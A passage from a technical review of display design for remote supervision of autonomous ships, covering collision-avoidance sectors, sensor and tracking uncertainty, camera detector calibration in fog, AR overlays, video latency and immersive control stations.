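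Clutter is the most obvious problem. The example scene in the 2018 paper has nine ships. If each blocked 38°, together they could cover almost the entire ring, even if some would not come close for an hour. The prototype did not yet show which ship caused each blocked area or how soon own ship would enter it. The timing matters because a navigator may need to steer briefly through a distant ship's area to avoid a nearer ship. The paper suggests using about four shades of one colour to show the time remaining.

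Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska instead let the navigator filter the display by time, which would clear most of the ring but could hide the next problem. A safe version would bring the hidden areas back when the operator tried out a new course. The Japanese display described in *INT-NAV*, a document from IALA, the international body for marine aids to navigation, links ships with their areas by placing each danger zone directly above the ship's silhouette in a video picture.

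The shortage of evidence at sea has no such technical fix. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) gives an overview of 13 ecological designs, and Procee and colleagues, who cite it, note that most are for aviation. Their own papers describe a design without testing it, and TU Delft's repository lists no later work by Procee. In the simulator trials of danger areas, navigators chose the manoeuvres for a single ship, whereas a remote operator mostly judges manoeuvres chosen by software, perhaps on six ships. None of the trials measured whether a ring of blocked courses helps someone reject a bad manoeuvre.

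## Showing how sure the ship is of what it has detected

A display can show the uncertainty in a blocked sector's edges only if the software estimates its own errors. The software may be wrong about an object's position, motion or type, or about whether the object exists. These errors arise at different points between the sensor and the screen, so a single "confidence" figure cannot describe them all.

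### From radar echo to track

A marine radar measures how much power returns from each small cell of distance and bearing. Waves return power too, so the software usually keeps only echoes above a threshold. A high threshold removes false echoes from waves, but also weak echoes from small boats. *A Scalable Hybrid Track-Before-Detect Tracking System* (Herrmann, García-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a shore radar system in the Trondheim Fjord that uses a high threshold to detect ferries and cargo ships while also searching the raw radar picture for weaker targets. One of the test boats was 4.7 metres long and sat so low in the water that most of its echo came from the outboard engine and the two people on board.

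The software links detections from successive sweeps into a track, its running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. A common method is the Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position, compares the prediction with the new echo, and corrects the estimate according to the expected errors of both. Along with the estimated position **x̂**, it calculates a covariance matrix **P**, which describes how large the position errors are likely to be in each direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true position **x** lies inside the ellipse

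$$(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})^{\mathsf T}\,\mathbf{P}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}) \le c$$

with probability 1 − e^(−c/2). For a 95% ellipse, *c* is 5.99, and the ellipse extends about 2.4 standard deviations from its centre along each axis. An ellipse of one standard deviation contains the true position only 39% of the time, so the display has to state which one it draws.

Gaglione, Braca and colleagues (2024), in *Comments on "Variations of Joint Integrated Data Association"*, simulated a radar with standard deviations of 8 metres in distance and 1° in bearing. At six miles, the distance in the crossing encounter, 1° is about 195 metres. The 95% ellipse for a single echo would measure about 950 metres across the line of sight and 40 metres along it.

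This sideways error carries over into the estimated course and speed. If the radar turns once every 2.5 seconds and the errors of different sweeps are independent, a straight line fitted through three minutes of echoes would still leave a standard error of about 3° in the other ship's estimated course. The estimate would be off by 5° or more about one time in ten.

### What a 5° error does to the crossing

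In the crossing encounter, the tracker estimates that the other ship is steering 270°, due west. The table shows the CPA in nautical miles if the estimate is right and if it is wrong by 5° in either direction.

| Other ship's true course | Own ship holds course | Turns 40° to starboard | Turns 20° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265° | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 270° | 0.35 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 275° | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

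With a CPA limit of 1 mile, own ship should turn in all three cases, and the planned turn to starboard works in all of them. The error matters more with a limit of half a mile. If the software wrongly estimated the other ship's course as 265°, it would calculate a CPA of 0.6 miles and hold course, although the ships would pass at 0.35 miles.

Because both ships make 12 knots, each degree of error in the other ship's course shifts the blocked sector by one degree. A ring that allowed for an error of 5° either way would block courses from about 17° to port to 31° to starboard, instead of from 12° to port to 26° to starboard. On the ordinary ring, a 30° turn to starboard looks open, with a CPA of 1.2 miles, but a 5° error could reduce the CPA to slightly less than 1 mile.

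The scatter in bearing would also produce a speed error of about half a knot. Here the course and speed errors shift the CPA in the same direction, so together they give it a standard error of about 0.3 miles. Separate margins for course and speed would not show the operator this combined error. "CPA 0.35 miles, give or take 0.3" would be more useful, and the software can calculate it from the full covariance matrix.

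### Whether the object exists

An ellipse assumes that there is something to locate. Many trackers therefore also keep an existence probability, which rises when a sweep produces a matching echo and falls when it does not. If *r* is the present existence probability and *p* is the probability that the radar detects an existing object on one sweep, then after a sweep with no matching echo it becomes

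$$r' = \frac{r(1-p)}{1-rp}$$

The tracker in *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking* (2021) used an assumed detection probability of 0.8 and confirmed an object when its existence probability reached 0.99. With these values, and ignoring the chance that the object has left the area, one sweep without a detection lowers the existence probability from 0.99 to 0.95, a second to 0.80 and a third to 0.44.

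The calculation goes wrong if the tracker overestimates how often the radar will detect the object. *Estimation of Target Detectability for Maritime Target Tracking in the PDA Framework* says that detectability changes with the sea state and the vessel's angle to the radar. A small boat that turned end-on might appear on three sweeps in ten instead of eight, and the tracker could drop it while it was still there. The paper proposes estimating detectability as the track develops. *Sensor Combinations in Heterogeneous Multi-sensor Fusion for Maritime Target Tracking* (2019) describes a tracker that combines lidar (laser ranging), radar and two kinds of camera. This tracker keeps separate probabilities that an object exists and that it is visible.

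The display should keep the distinction between an object that is probably there but not currently visible and one that is probably a false echo. A single low number could mean either, and the first calls for caution while the second may not.

### Combining radar and AIS

At long range, an AIS report usually gives a more accurate position than radar. Gaglione and colleagues point out that an AIS report cannot be a false alarm in the way a wave echo can, because the ship itself transmits it, although a ship can deliberately transmit false information. Reports can also stop for several minutes or even hours, as they did in the 2021 fusion paper's data.

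The software has to decide which AIS report belongs to which radar track. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares position, speed and course, dividing each difference by its expected error. It rejects pairs that differ by more than a set limit, called a gate, and chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total difference. It then matches the combined tracks with objects in the camera picture by bearing and distance. Two ships on nearly the same bearing are easy to confuse, because a single camera measures distance poorly. If the software matched them wrongly, the operator might see the right number of ships but with their names swapped, and radio the wrong one.

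Once the software accepts a match, it merges the measurements, which can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose two sources place a ship 400 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 100 metres in every direction. A gate that accepts 99% of genuine pairs would let this pair through. A Kalman filter would then put the ship halfway between the two positions, with a standard deviation of 71 metres. The resulting 95% ellipse reaches only 173 metres from its centre, so it excludes both original positions, which are each 200 metres away. The ellipse is small because the filter calculates it from the expected errors, not from how well the measurements agree.

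If AIS data is lost and the software switches abruptly from combined data to radar alone, the tracked ship's position, speed and course may jump on the screen. NavEYE smooths this transition, which gives the collision avoidance system a steadier track. But smoothing also removes a sign that a source has dropped out, so the display needs a label that changes from "radar + AIS" to "radar only".

### What a camera detector's score means

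A camera can help identify the kind of object. A neural network draws a box around each object it finds and gives it a class, such as "sailing boat", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% probability that the class is correct. A large network can learn to give higher scores than its accuracy on new pictures justifies, because training fits its scores to a set of labelled pictures. Salt on the lens or an unfamiliar type of boat can also make the network wrong more often without lowering its scores.

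A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. By the definition in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), 80 of 100 predictions scored 0.8 should be correct. If only 70 of 100 detections scored 0.9 are real objects, the detector is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

The expected calibration error averages such gaps. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) adapted it to detectors by using precision, the share of detections that are real. The calculation, as *Cal-DETR* (2023) sets it out, sorts the detections into *B* bins by score:

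$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{|S(b)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{precision}(b)-\text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here, |*S*(*b*)| is the number of detections in bin *b* and |*D*| is the total. Suppose the same detector also produced 100 detections scored 0.5, of which 40 were real. Each bin holds half the detections, so the error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15. A supplier could correct the display by showing 70% wherever the network gives 0.9.

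A low calibration error is not enough, though, because a detector can have one and still be overconfident in some conditions. For example, a detector might give 1,000 detections a score of 0.9, 900 of them in clear weather and 100 in fog. If 855 of the clear-weather detections and 45 of the fog detections are real, the detector is right 90% of the time overall and its calibration error is zero, but in fog it is right only 45% of the time.

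The 2020 paper found a similar problem within pictures. A correction that used the box's position had an ordinary calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 1.1% for one that ignored it, but it was better calibrated across different parts of the picture. A control centre should therefore ask suppliers for separate results by visibility, light and the object's apparent size.

Covariance needs the same scrutiny. If the true position falls outside the 95% ellipse a quarter of the time, the ellipse is too small. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a trust factor for each tracked ship, which reflects how reliable the filter's uncertainty estimate is. The paper uses this factor in the ship's control software, but designers could also use it to determine when the display should draw a larger ellipse.

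### Fog, glare, darkness and small boats

*Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026) measured how much haze reduces a detector's accuracy. The detector, YOLO11, was trained on real pictures of ships near Singapore and tested on pictures from a simulator. Accuracy is given as mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half. The last column shows the accuracy after the pictures were processed with the dehazing program that, of the six tested, worked best at most visibilities.

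| Visibility (metres) | mAP50, original pictures | mAP50 after dehazing |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.695 | 0.703 |
| 2,000 | 0.587 | 0.681 |
| 1,000 | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| 500 | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| 300 | 0.078 | 0.314 |

The ships and camera positions were the same at every visibility, so haze alone explains the decline. The steepest fall was between 800 and 500 metres of visibility. The original pictures scored 0.424 at 800 metres. A ship that sailed into slightly thicker fog could therefore lose most of its camera detections quickly, and the operator would need a visibility warning as well as the scores of the remaining detections.

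The paper also converts improved accuracy into a visibility distance. In its example, dehazing a scene with 800 metres of visibility makes the detector perform as it would at 2,009 metres. The paper treats this as grounds for easing traffic restrictions. That seems unsafe, because an average over many pictures does not show whether the detector would find the one small boat ahead, and dehazing a picture ashore does not help officers on other ships to see.

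Haze also limits when a camera can help. With 4,000 metres of visibility in the crossing encounter, the other ship would come into view only about seven and a half minutes before the closest approach, if own ship held course. By then, the planned 40° turn would have been inside the blocked sector for six minutes. Until the other ship came into view, the lack of a camera detection would be no evidence against the radar track, so the software should not use it to lower the track's existence probability.

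These results do not carry over directly to glare or darkness. Glare can hide one part of a picture while the rest stays sharp. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists glare and low light as sources of interference for ordinary cameras. Thermal cameras work at night, but hot backgrounds and heavy rain interfere with them. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) lists ripples, clouds and wakes as causes of false and missed detections of ships in infrared remote-sensing images.

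A detector may even rely on the wake to find the vessel. *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) warns that average precision, the usual measure of accuracy, does not reveal this reliance. Such a detector could do well in tests with moving ships but miss a drifting boat, which has no wake and may be unable to get out of the way.

Small objects are harder to detect. In *Why Domain Matters* (2026), a study of underwater pictures, low visibility reduced detection accuracy (mAP50) by 17 points out of 100 on average, and small size reduced it by up to 23. Water scatters light differently from air, so these figures are only a rough guide to detection at the surface. The choice of radar also matters. Liu, Song and colleagues note that S-band radar works well in bad weather but resolves small targets less well than X-band radar, which rain and snow weaken more.

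### Ways to show uncertainty

No single form of display suits every kind of uncertainty. The table compares seven for the crossing encounter.

| Form | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | Where the other ship may be now or at the CPA | Clutter in heavy traffic, and no information about existence |
| Fading | That the last detection is getting old | The operator may overlook a faint symbol for a real boat |
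| Number | "70% likely to be a sailing boat" | It looks exact even if nobody has calibrated it |
| Word | "Probable sailing boat" | People may understand "probable" differently |
| Source label | "Radar + AIS, last report 8 seconds ago" | The operator has to know each sensor's weaknesses |
| Marked disagreement | Radar and AIS positions joined by a line | Frequent small differences could become a nuisance |
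| Marked blind sector | An area where glare has blinded the camera | The operator may stop noticing a permanent marking |

Some evidence on ellipses comes from submarines, whose passive sonar gives the direction of another vessel but not its distance. *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments* (Brolese, 2005) summarises a 1994 experiment by Kirschenbaum and Arruda, which suggested that experienced submarine officers estimated distance more accurately with a graphic display of the uncertainty than with a verbal one.

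Brolese then tested 24 university students with ellipses of 50%, 75%, 95% and 99%, a plain dot, and a table of figures. Most analyses showed little difference between the six displays. The 99% and 95% ellipses did best, in that order, when the students had to give a range of distances that was as narrow as possible but still included the true one. This is modest support for using large ellipses to judge how far away a vessel might be, but it does not show that people choose better manoeuvres with them. The students also watched one vessel at a time, whereas a remote operator may have dozens on the screen.

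In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, showing a software agent's uncertainty mainly helped people reject its bad advice. The task was closer to a remote operator's but came from another domain. Neither that experiment nor the submarine tests can establish whether fading, words or source labels work best at sea.

Fading seems the riskiest way to show a doubtful object because it makes the symbol less noticeable just when the operator may need to look more closely. A bright symbol with a dashed outline would be safer. To show uncertainty in position and course, the display could give a margin of error for the CPA of every threatening ship and draw the ellipse only for the ship the operator selects. The display should alert the operator when sensors disagree in a way that could change the manoeuvre. If AIS gives the other ship's course as 270° and radar gives 275°, but the planned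 turn works either way, a small mark is enough.

The source label may be the most useful addition for an operator responding to an alarm. It is short, does not depend on calibration, and shows what to check next. For instance, if a track comes only from the camera, the operator can look at the picture.

### Objects the system has missed

A boat that the system has not detected has no track, so the screen shows no ellipse, label or score for it, and it looks the same as empty water. *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) notes that, in theory, every location a detector disregards has a score of 0. But the score is 0 whether the camera has a clear view of open water or is facing the sun and may have missed a boat.

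Calibration does not reveal missed boats either, because the detection version of calibration error includes only the detections that the network made. A detector that found 10 of 100 boats could have a calibration error of zero. Running several detectors helps if at least one finds the boat. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) does this for microscope images and averages the detectors' scores, counting 0 for each detector that missed an object. If two of five detectors gave a boat 0.9 and the others missed it, the average would be 0.36, and the display could show the boat as doubtful. If all five missed it, the boat would not appear.

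Designers also have to balance missed objects against false ones. Gaglione and colleagues compared two trackers on nine simulated ships whose paths crossed near one point, using a radar that detected each ship on only half of its scans. They measured the error from missed and false ships separately, in metres. The first tracker had an error of 532 m for missed ships and 138 m for false ones, while the second had 395 m and 272 m. The first would show the operator fewer false objects, but it lost some of the ships after they had crossed. For collision avoidance, the second tracker's errors are probably more acceptable, provided that the false tracks do not cause needless turns.

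The software can create blind areas of its own. To remove echoes from land, Herrmann and colleagues blanked out every radar cell that consistently returned a strong echo, along with the cells around it. This mask also removed fixed objects such as buoys. They processed only echoes from about 1.2 to 12.4 kilometres from the radar. These choices are reasonable for tracking ships across a fjord, but an operator who did not know about them could mistake the blank areas for clear water. Dalhaug, Stahl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* that an imprecise land mask can hide kayaks from a vessel about to dock, because kayaks are small and often close to the quay. They use lidar to map the docking area more precisely, which allows a tighter mask.

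A display should therefore shade the areas that the sensors cannot see or that the software ignores, and show the reason for each. It could also show how much a lack of detections lowers the chance that an object is there. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an area contains a small boat, and the sensors would detect it half the time. If they detect nothing, the chance falls only to about 1%. The main tracker that Herrmann and colleagues used already estimates where undetected objects may be, so a designer could show this estimate as shading on the chart.

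The shading would need realistic detection rates, which are hard to measure because someone has to know about the boats the system missed. Herrmann and colleagues fitted their two test boats with satellite positioning and used AIS for the other vessels, assuming that nobody else was on the water. Under that assumption, a kayak the radar correctly tracked would count as a false alarm, and one it missed would not count at all.

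A better test for a control centre would be to send boats of several sizes, with known positions, through every sector around the ship in different sea states and light, and record how often the system misses them. The display could then show, for example, that in the current sea state the ship does not reliably detect boats under six metres long that are more than half a mile away. The operator would have no track to check for an undetected boat, but could still slow the ship, turn a camera towards the area or ask any crew on board to keep a lookout.

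## Video walls, augmented reality and virtual bridges

Pointing a camera at a doubtful patch of water helps only if the operator can find the boat in the picture. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a 60° view, a five-metre boat a mile away is only four or five pixels long. Unlike an officer on the bridge, who could pick up binoculars, an operator ashore has only what the camera and the connection deliver, plus whatever the software draws on top.

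A control centre can show the ship's surroundings in three ways. Live video includes objects that the detectors missed, but gives no names, speeds or distances. Augmented reality lays graphics over the video, so that a ship's name and closest point of approach can appear beside it. A virtual bridge puts the operator in a computer-drawn scene based on charts and tracks. It needs little data and stays clear in fog or darkness, but it omits any boat that has no track. A panoramic wall or a headset can surround the operator with any of these views.

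### Placing a label on a ship

Procee and colleagues correct their bridge overlay for the ship's attitude and motion and for the observer's position and direction of view. In an overlay for operators ashore, the camera's position and direction replace the observer's. The software calculates an object's distance and bearing from the camera, using the object's position from radar or AIS. It then corrects for the camera's direction, which depends on the ship's heading, pitch and roll and on how the camera is mounted. Finally, a model of the lens converts the resulting angles into a pixel position.

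For a level camera whose lens keeps straight lines straight, the label's place is

$$u = f\tan\alpha, \qquad v = \frac{f\,h}{d\cos\alpha}$$

where *u* is the number of pixels to the right of the picture's centre and *v* the number below it. The angle between the camera's axis and the object's bearing is *α*, the object's distance is *d*, and the camera's height above the water is *h*. The focal length in pixels, *f*, is 960/tan 30° = 1,663 for this camera.

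A 60° view across 1,920 pixels has an average of 32 pixels per degree (29 in the middle and 39 at the edges). A heading error of 1° therefore moves a label by about 32 pixels, or 65 metres at 2 miles. A 100-metre ship seen side-on at that distance is 45 pixels long, so a label meant for the middle of the hull would land just beyond the bow or stern, perhaps on another ship further away.

Vertical placement is even more sensitive. From a camera 20 metres up, the waterline of a ship 1 mile away is only 0.6° below the horizontal, or 18 pixels. At 2 miles it is 9 pixels. All the water from 1 mile out to the horizon fits into this strip, so a small pitch error can make a mark on the water appear much nearer or farther than it should.

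| Error | Labels affected | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Heading wrong by 1° | All, sideways | 29 pixels in the middle of the picture |
| Pitch wrong by 0.3° | All, up or down | 9 pixels; a mark meant for 1 mile falls on water 1.9 or 0.7 miles away |
| Roll wrong by 1° | Those near the left and right edges, in opposite directions | 17 pixels |
| Own position wrong by 50 metres sideways | Mostly those of near objects | 90 pixels at half a mile, 9 pixels at 5 miles |
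| Track 10 seconds old, ship crossing at 12 knots | Only that ship's | 28 pixels at 2 miles |

The pattern of the shifts can help an operator find the cause. If every label is shifted to the same side by a similar amount, the heading is probably wrong, whereas a wrong position mostly shifts the labels of near objects. The display could make this easier by drawing the calculated horizon and the outline of one charted lighthouse. If the drawn horizon does not match the real one, the operator knows not to trust any distance marked on the water. The operator cannot make this check in fog, when they would most like to rely on the labels.

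### Late pictures and lost pictures

Video always reaches the shore late, because compressing, sending and decoding it takes time. Compression usually saves bandwidth by sending mainly the changes between frames, so a lost packet can leave part of the picture smeared until the next complete frame arrives.

*Remote-Controlled Tug Operation via VR/AR*, by Byeon, Grundmann and Burmeister, describes a German project on uncrewed harbour tugs. The operator wore a headset that combined a virtual bridge with video from a 360° camera. Delay and packet loss caused serious faults in the picture, and the designers switched the video off whenever the tug had only its satellite connection. The virtual bridge showed the quality of each connection on a scale from 1 to 5. A lidar sensor provided a second view of nearby objects, which needed little bandwidth once software had reduced the number of measurements.

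In a test with a scale model, the operator noticed no significant delay. This is encouraging, but the test was a demonstration and does not show how much delay an operator could tolerate with a full-size tug.

The effect of delay depends on the task. A ferry docking at 2 knots moves about a metre per second, so a picture one second old makes the quay look a metre further away than it is. In the crossing encounter, the two ships start six miles apart and close at about 9 metres per second, so a one-second delay makes no practical difference.

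Delay can also misalign the graphics with the picture. A heading or pitch reading is only a few bytes, so it may arrive before the video frame captured at the same moment. If the software draws labels from the newest readings, they slide off the objects whenever the ship moves. A ship that pitches 2° either way every eight seconds moves at up to 1.6° per second, so a mismatch of 0.2 seconds produces the 0.3° error in the table.

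To prevent this, the ship has to stamp each frame with its capture time. The software ashore can then place the graphics using the ship's attitude and the tracked objects' positions at that time, even if it has newer data. Drawing the graphics on board before transmission would also keep them aligned, but the operator could not switch them off to see what they covered, and compression could blur the text.

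Well-aligned labels can make an old picture look live. A frozen view of open sea also looks much like a current one. The display should therefore show the video's age, and cover or grey out the video once it is too old to use.

Where the connection is too slow for video, a virtual scene can fill in between still pictures. *VR Teleoperation to support a GPS-free Positioning System in a Marine Environment*, by Lager, Topp and Malec, describes such an interface, designed for a satellite link of 256 kilobits per second. The ship sends a 360° picture of about 30 kilobytes every ten seconds and a sharper picture of about 3 kilobytes every second, taken in the direction the operator is pointing. Together they use only 48 kilobits per second. In the headset, the operator stands on a virtual ship in a three-dimensional world made from maps and sea charts, with the camera pictures above it. The virtual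 ship keeps moving between pictures according to the real ship's reported heading and speed.

A panorama every ten seconds would be enough to watch the crossing encounter develop, because the other ship's bearing changes slowly. It would be less useful during a turn, since at 1° per second the ship's heading would change by 10° between panoramas.

### Graphics above the horizon

OpenBridge includes an AR framework for overlays and map views. Its designers place a button for each "point of interest", such as a ship, buoy or lighthouse, in rows above the horizon. Ships have square buttons, while buoys and lighthouses have round ones. An icon shows whether radar, AIS or a camera detected a moving object, so an operator who doubts a track can check its source. If the operator selects a ship, its button moves to the top row. The designers recommend giving the ship the same number on the radar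 and the ECDIS.

Placing the buttons in a row above the horizon leaves the water uncovered. Each button only has to be on the right bearing, so it can still identify a ship correctly when pitch errors throw off the overlay's vertical alignment. OpenBridge also has frames that surround an object on the water, dashed for AIS and square for a camera detection. These frames need accurate pitch as well as heading.

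Hansa (2021) described an earlier version of the rules, which allowed only sea-related graphics below the horizon because anything drawn there could hide an object in the water. That version also provided for "masked areas" where no information could appear. Graphics are safer above the horizon, but they can still hide a nearby ship's masthead lights, a bridge or high land.

Crowding is harder to solve, because distant ships appear close together near the horizon and their buttons overlap. OpenBridge's design merges overlapping buttons into a group, which the operator has to open to see the individual ships. The group shows the most important icon, but the designers have not defined what counts as most important. For collision avoidance, a ship with a small CPA should probably never be hidden in a group.

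The operator can also filter objects by distance and choose whether to show graphics for all objects, only selected ones or none. The designers insist that an unobstructed view be available at any time. That is a good rule for a control centre too, because the video may be the operator's only chance to spot a boat without a track.

Equipment makers already sell similar overlays. Furuno's Envision system, for example, marks ships, buoys and landmarks on a bridge screen. The standard for navigation displays, IEC 62288, provides icons that designers can reuse, but it does not specifically cover these overlays.

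OpenAR, which set out to add AR components to OpenBridge, could help spread a common style. The Research Council of Norway lists Kongsberg Maritime, Equinor and the Norwegian Maritime Authority among the project's partners. Nordby, OpenBridge's founder, told Maritime Reporter (2024) that most of the project's demonstrations had been point-of-interest displays, which identify what is around the ship.

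### Panoramas, headsets and the Prometheus workstation

A single screen shows only part of the horizon, often at the wrong size. For objects in a 60° picture to appear as large as they would from the ship, the operator would have to sit 52 centimetres from a screen 60 centimetres wide. From a metre away, everything looks about half that size, and an operator who judges distance by eye may think that a quay is further off than it is.

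A panoramic wall or curved screen can correct both problems if the designers match it to the cameras, but it needs several cameras and a lot of data. A 225° panorama at 32 pixels per degree is 7,200 pixels wide, nearly four times the width of the single-camera picture. A ferry near the coast may have a network that can carry this much data, but a cargo ship on a slow satellite link does not.

NTNU's Prometheus workstation has a panorama of this width. According to the Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the researchers developed it over seven design cycles, starting with a single screen in a van. The finished workstation adds haptic feedback and spatial audio, which can let the operator hear which side a sound comes from. The researchers tested it with the small autonomous ferry *milliAmpere1* and improved it using operators' comments, usability tests and biometric measurements. They report much better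 situation awareness, lower mental load and more efficient operation.

The published account gives no figures for these gains. It also attributes them to the panorama, sound, feedback and controls together, so a centre with a limited budget cannot tell which to buy. Sound would be cheap to add first because it uses far less bandwidth than video, and it can reach an operator who is looking at another ship.

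A headset provides a full panorama without a wall of screens, but it hides the desk. The operator in the German tug project had trouble at first with the unfamiliar hand controllers. Adding levers like those on a real tug made steering easier because the operator could feel their position. Byeon and colleagues concluded that gestures alone were not enough. They also favoured a pass-through view, in which cameras on the headset show the real room.

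### What people did with overlays

Most evidence on overlays comes from navigators on simulated bridges, not from operators in control centres. *Impacts of Wearable Augmented Reality Displays on operator performance* (Rowen, Grabowski and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment, in which 211 licensed American mariners each spent about 30 minutes taking a container ship into or out of New York harbour. Of these, 140 wore smart glasses. The last part of the passage included poor visibility, equipment failures and other ships that behaved unpredictably.

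The mariners who wore the glasses kept closer to the planned track, showed better seamanship and scored higher on perceiving and understanding the situation. They did not pass other ships at a significantly greater distance. Their median time to answer a request rose from 5.8 to 6.3 seconds, a difference that Rowen and colleagues think may not matter on a ship.

These results have limited relevance to video overlays because the glasses showed readings such as heading, speed and CPA as text, without attaching them to objects in the view. On the bridge, the same readings were spread over several displays, so the mariners may have benefited mainly from having them in one place. A seated operator ashore could see them together on an ordinary screen.

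In a smaller experiment, seventeen licensed navigators and nautical students analysed twelve simulated situations, six with AR and six without. AR reduced the time they spent looking down by a factor of 2.67 but did not significantly improve their average situation awareness. The time saved matters on a bridge with windows, but a remote operator would benefit only when video was the main source of information.

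Visibility may determine whether an added display helps. Twelve Norwegian navigation students tried the ring of lights that marks the bearings of nearby objects. They looked for 13 objects along a simulated route with the radar switched off. The table shows how many objects the group missed in total.

| Visibility | Missed without the ring | Missed with the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 6 |
| Poor | 17 | 9 |

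The students also identified objects about 21 seconds sooner with the ring, but the difference was not statistically significant. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they fit the plausible idea that extra graphics help people find things that are hard to see and compete for their attention when the view is clear.

The main worry for remote supervision is that labels may draw attention away from objects that have none. An operator who sees eight labelled ships may check those eight and overlook an unlabelled kayak between them. This is a form of attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on part of a display and miss what happens elsewhere. In simulator experiments with sixteen marine engineers, highlighting a few critical readings was promising, but some ways of giving access to less important readings could cause tunnelling. The engineers were monitoring machinery,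 though, and the results from navigators do not separate labelled objects from unlabelled ones, so they do not show whether an operator with an overlay will still notice the kayak.

It would be sensible to hide the labels briefly when the operator first opens a ship's video, so that the operator looks at the water before seeing what the software has marked. This would suit routine checks better than alarms, when the operator needs to find the threatening ship at once.

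### What immersion added

In *Remote supervision of an autonomous surface vehicle using virtual reality*, Lager and Topp (2019) compared a conventional interface with a three-dimensional scene, shown on a screen and in a headset, and found several benefits of the three-dimensional versions. *Smart Technologies for Unmanned Surface Vessels* also reports that people had fewer accidents and understood a simulated situation better with a three-dimensional interface than with a traditional one. Because that interface relies on maps and detected objects, the result does not show whether it helps with objects that the sensors miss.

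In a later test by Lager and colleagues, sixteen people, mostly from Lund University and a shipyard, wore the low-bandwidth headset while supervising a boat through recordings of a trip in a Swedish archipelago. The boat's navigation system estimated its position without GPS. When participants pointed at the same landmark in the camera picture and in the virtual world, the software used the bearing to correct the estimate, and accuracy improved significantly. An ordinary chart display cannot provide this check on its own, because it draws the ship at the position the navigation system estimates, even if someone is jamming or faking the GPS signal.

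The evidence that immersion helps with routine monitoring is weaker. In *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust* (Gregor, 2023), 39 people monitored a simulated autonomous container ship among Arctic ice. Each used a desktop screen, a large projection and a headset for about eight minutes at a time, and answered three sets of questions during each run.

On average, people answered most accurately with the projection, but the overall differences in accuracy were not significant. With the headset, they were clearly slower to accept a prompt to answer questions, partly because its controllers were harder to point with than a mouse, and motion sickness tended to increase. Workload was lowest with the desktop in the full group, but its advantage over the projection was negligible among people with more technical experience.

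Gregor recommends a large projection for control centres because he gives most weight to situation awareness. His data support this recommendation less well than his doubts about headsets. He compared many measures in several subgroups of participants, so some differences are likely to look significant by chance. Still, the projector was over 20 years old and had poor contrast, so a modern one might do better.

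An experiment on monitoring satellites helps to separate the effects of visualisation from those of immersion. Adding visualisations improved people's understanding of the situation and their ability to predict what would happen next. Showing the visualisations in a headset made people worse at perceiving what was there and did not significantly change workload or usability. The results may not apply to ships, but they suggest that designers should try a three-dimensional view on an ordinary screen before asking operators to wear a headset.

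### When presence helps and when the chart is enough

The case for giving operators a sense of being on board is strongest during docking, when they have to judge small distances, notice people on the quay and feel or hear that a thruster has responded. A chart shows little or none of this. A panorama with sound and physical controls seems worth its cost at a station used for docking, if the connection is fast enough.

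In the open-sea crossing encounter, however, a 150-metre ship six miles away would be about 15 pixels long in the middle of the camera's picture, and its change in bearing over ten minutes would move it fewer than 90 pixels. Nobody could judge the passing distance or the size of a safe turn from this, but a chart with CPA figures and a ring of blocked courses shows both. Making the operator feel present on the ship would not add that information.

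Video remains useful for checking the water into which the ship will turn. Before the planned 40° turn to starboard, the operator should look there for any small boat that the system is not tracking. A forward camera with a 60° view covers only 30° to either side, so it would miss both that water and the other ship, which is 48° off the bow. The operator needs a wider view or a camera that can turn, but not an immersive display.

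Overlays are most valuable when the operator can see something but cannot identify it. Before the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with a tanker in 2018, the frigate's crew mistook the tanker's deck lights for lights at the oil terminal behind it. City lights can hide beacons in much the same way, both from a bridge at night and in a camera picture sent ashore. An AIS label above the tanker's lights could have shown that they belonged to a ship. A label 1° out might have pointed at the terminal instead, so this use depends heavily on accurate registration.

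When an operator supervises several ships, a strong sense of presence on one of them can be a disadvantage. An operator in a headset cannot glance at a colleague's screen or at the fleet overview, and the software would have to show alarms from the other ships inside the headset. A chart-centred desk with video on demand is therefore the better default for routine supervision.

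## Showing what the ship plans to do

When an operator's desk is centred on a chart, the chart can show the ship's next manoeuvre alongside the traffic and shoals the ship has to avoid. A line is the obvious way to show the planned track, but the operator also has to know when the ship will turn, whether it will wait for permission, and which nearby ships the plan takes into account.

### Four stages, from detection to control

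In 2000, the automation researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer could then choose how much to automate at each stage. In a talk, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023), Koen van de Merwe of DNV instead used the stages to decide what an automated system should disclose to the person supervising it.

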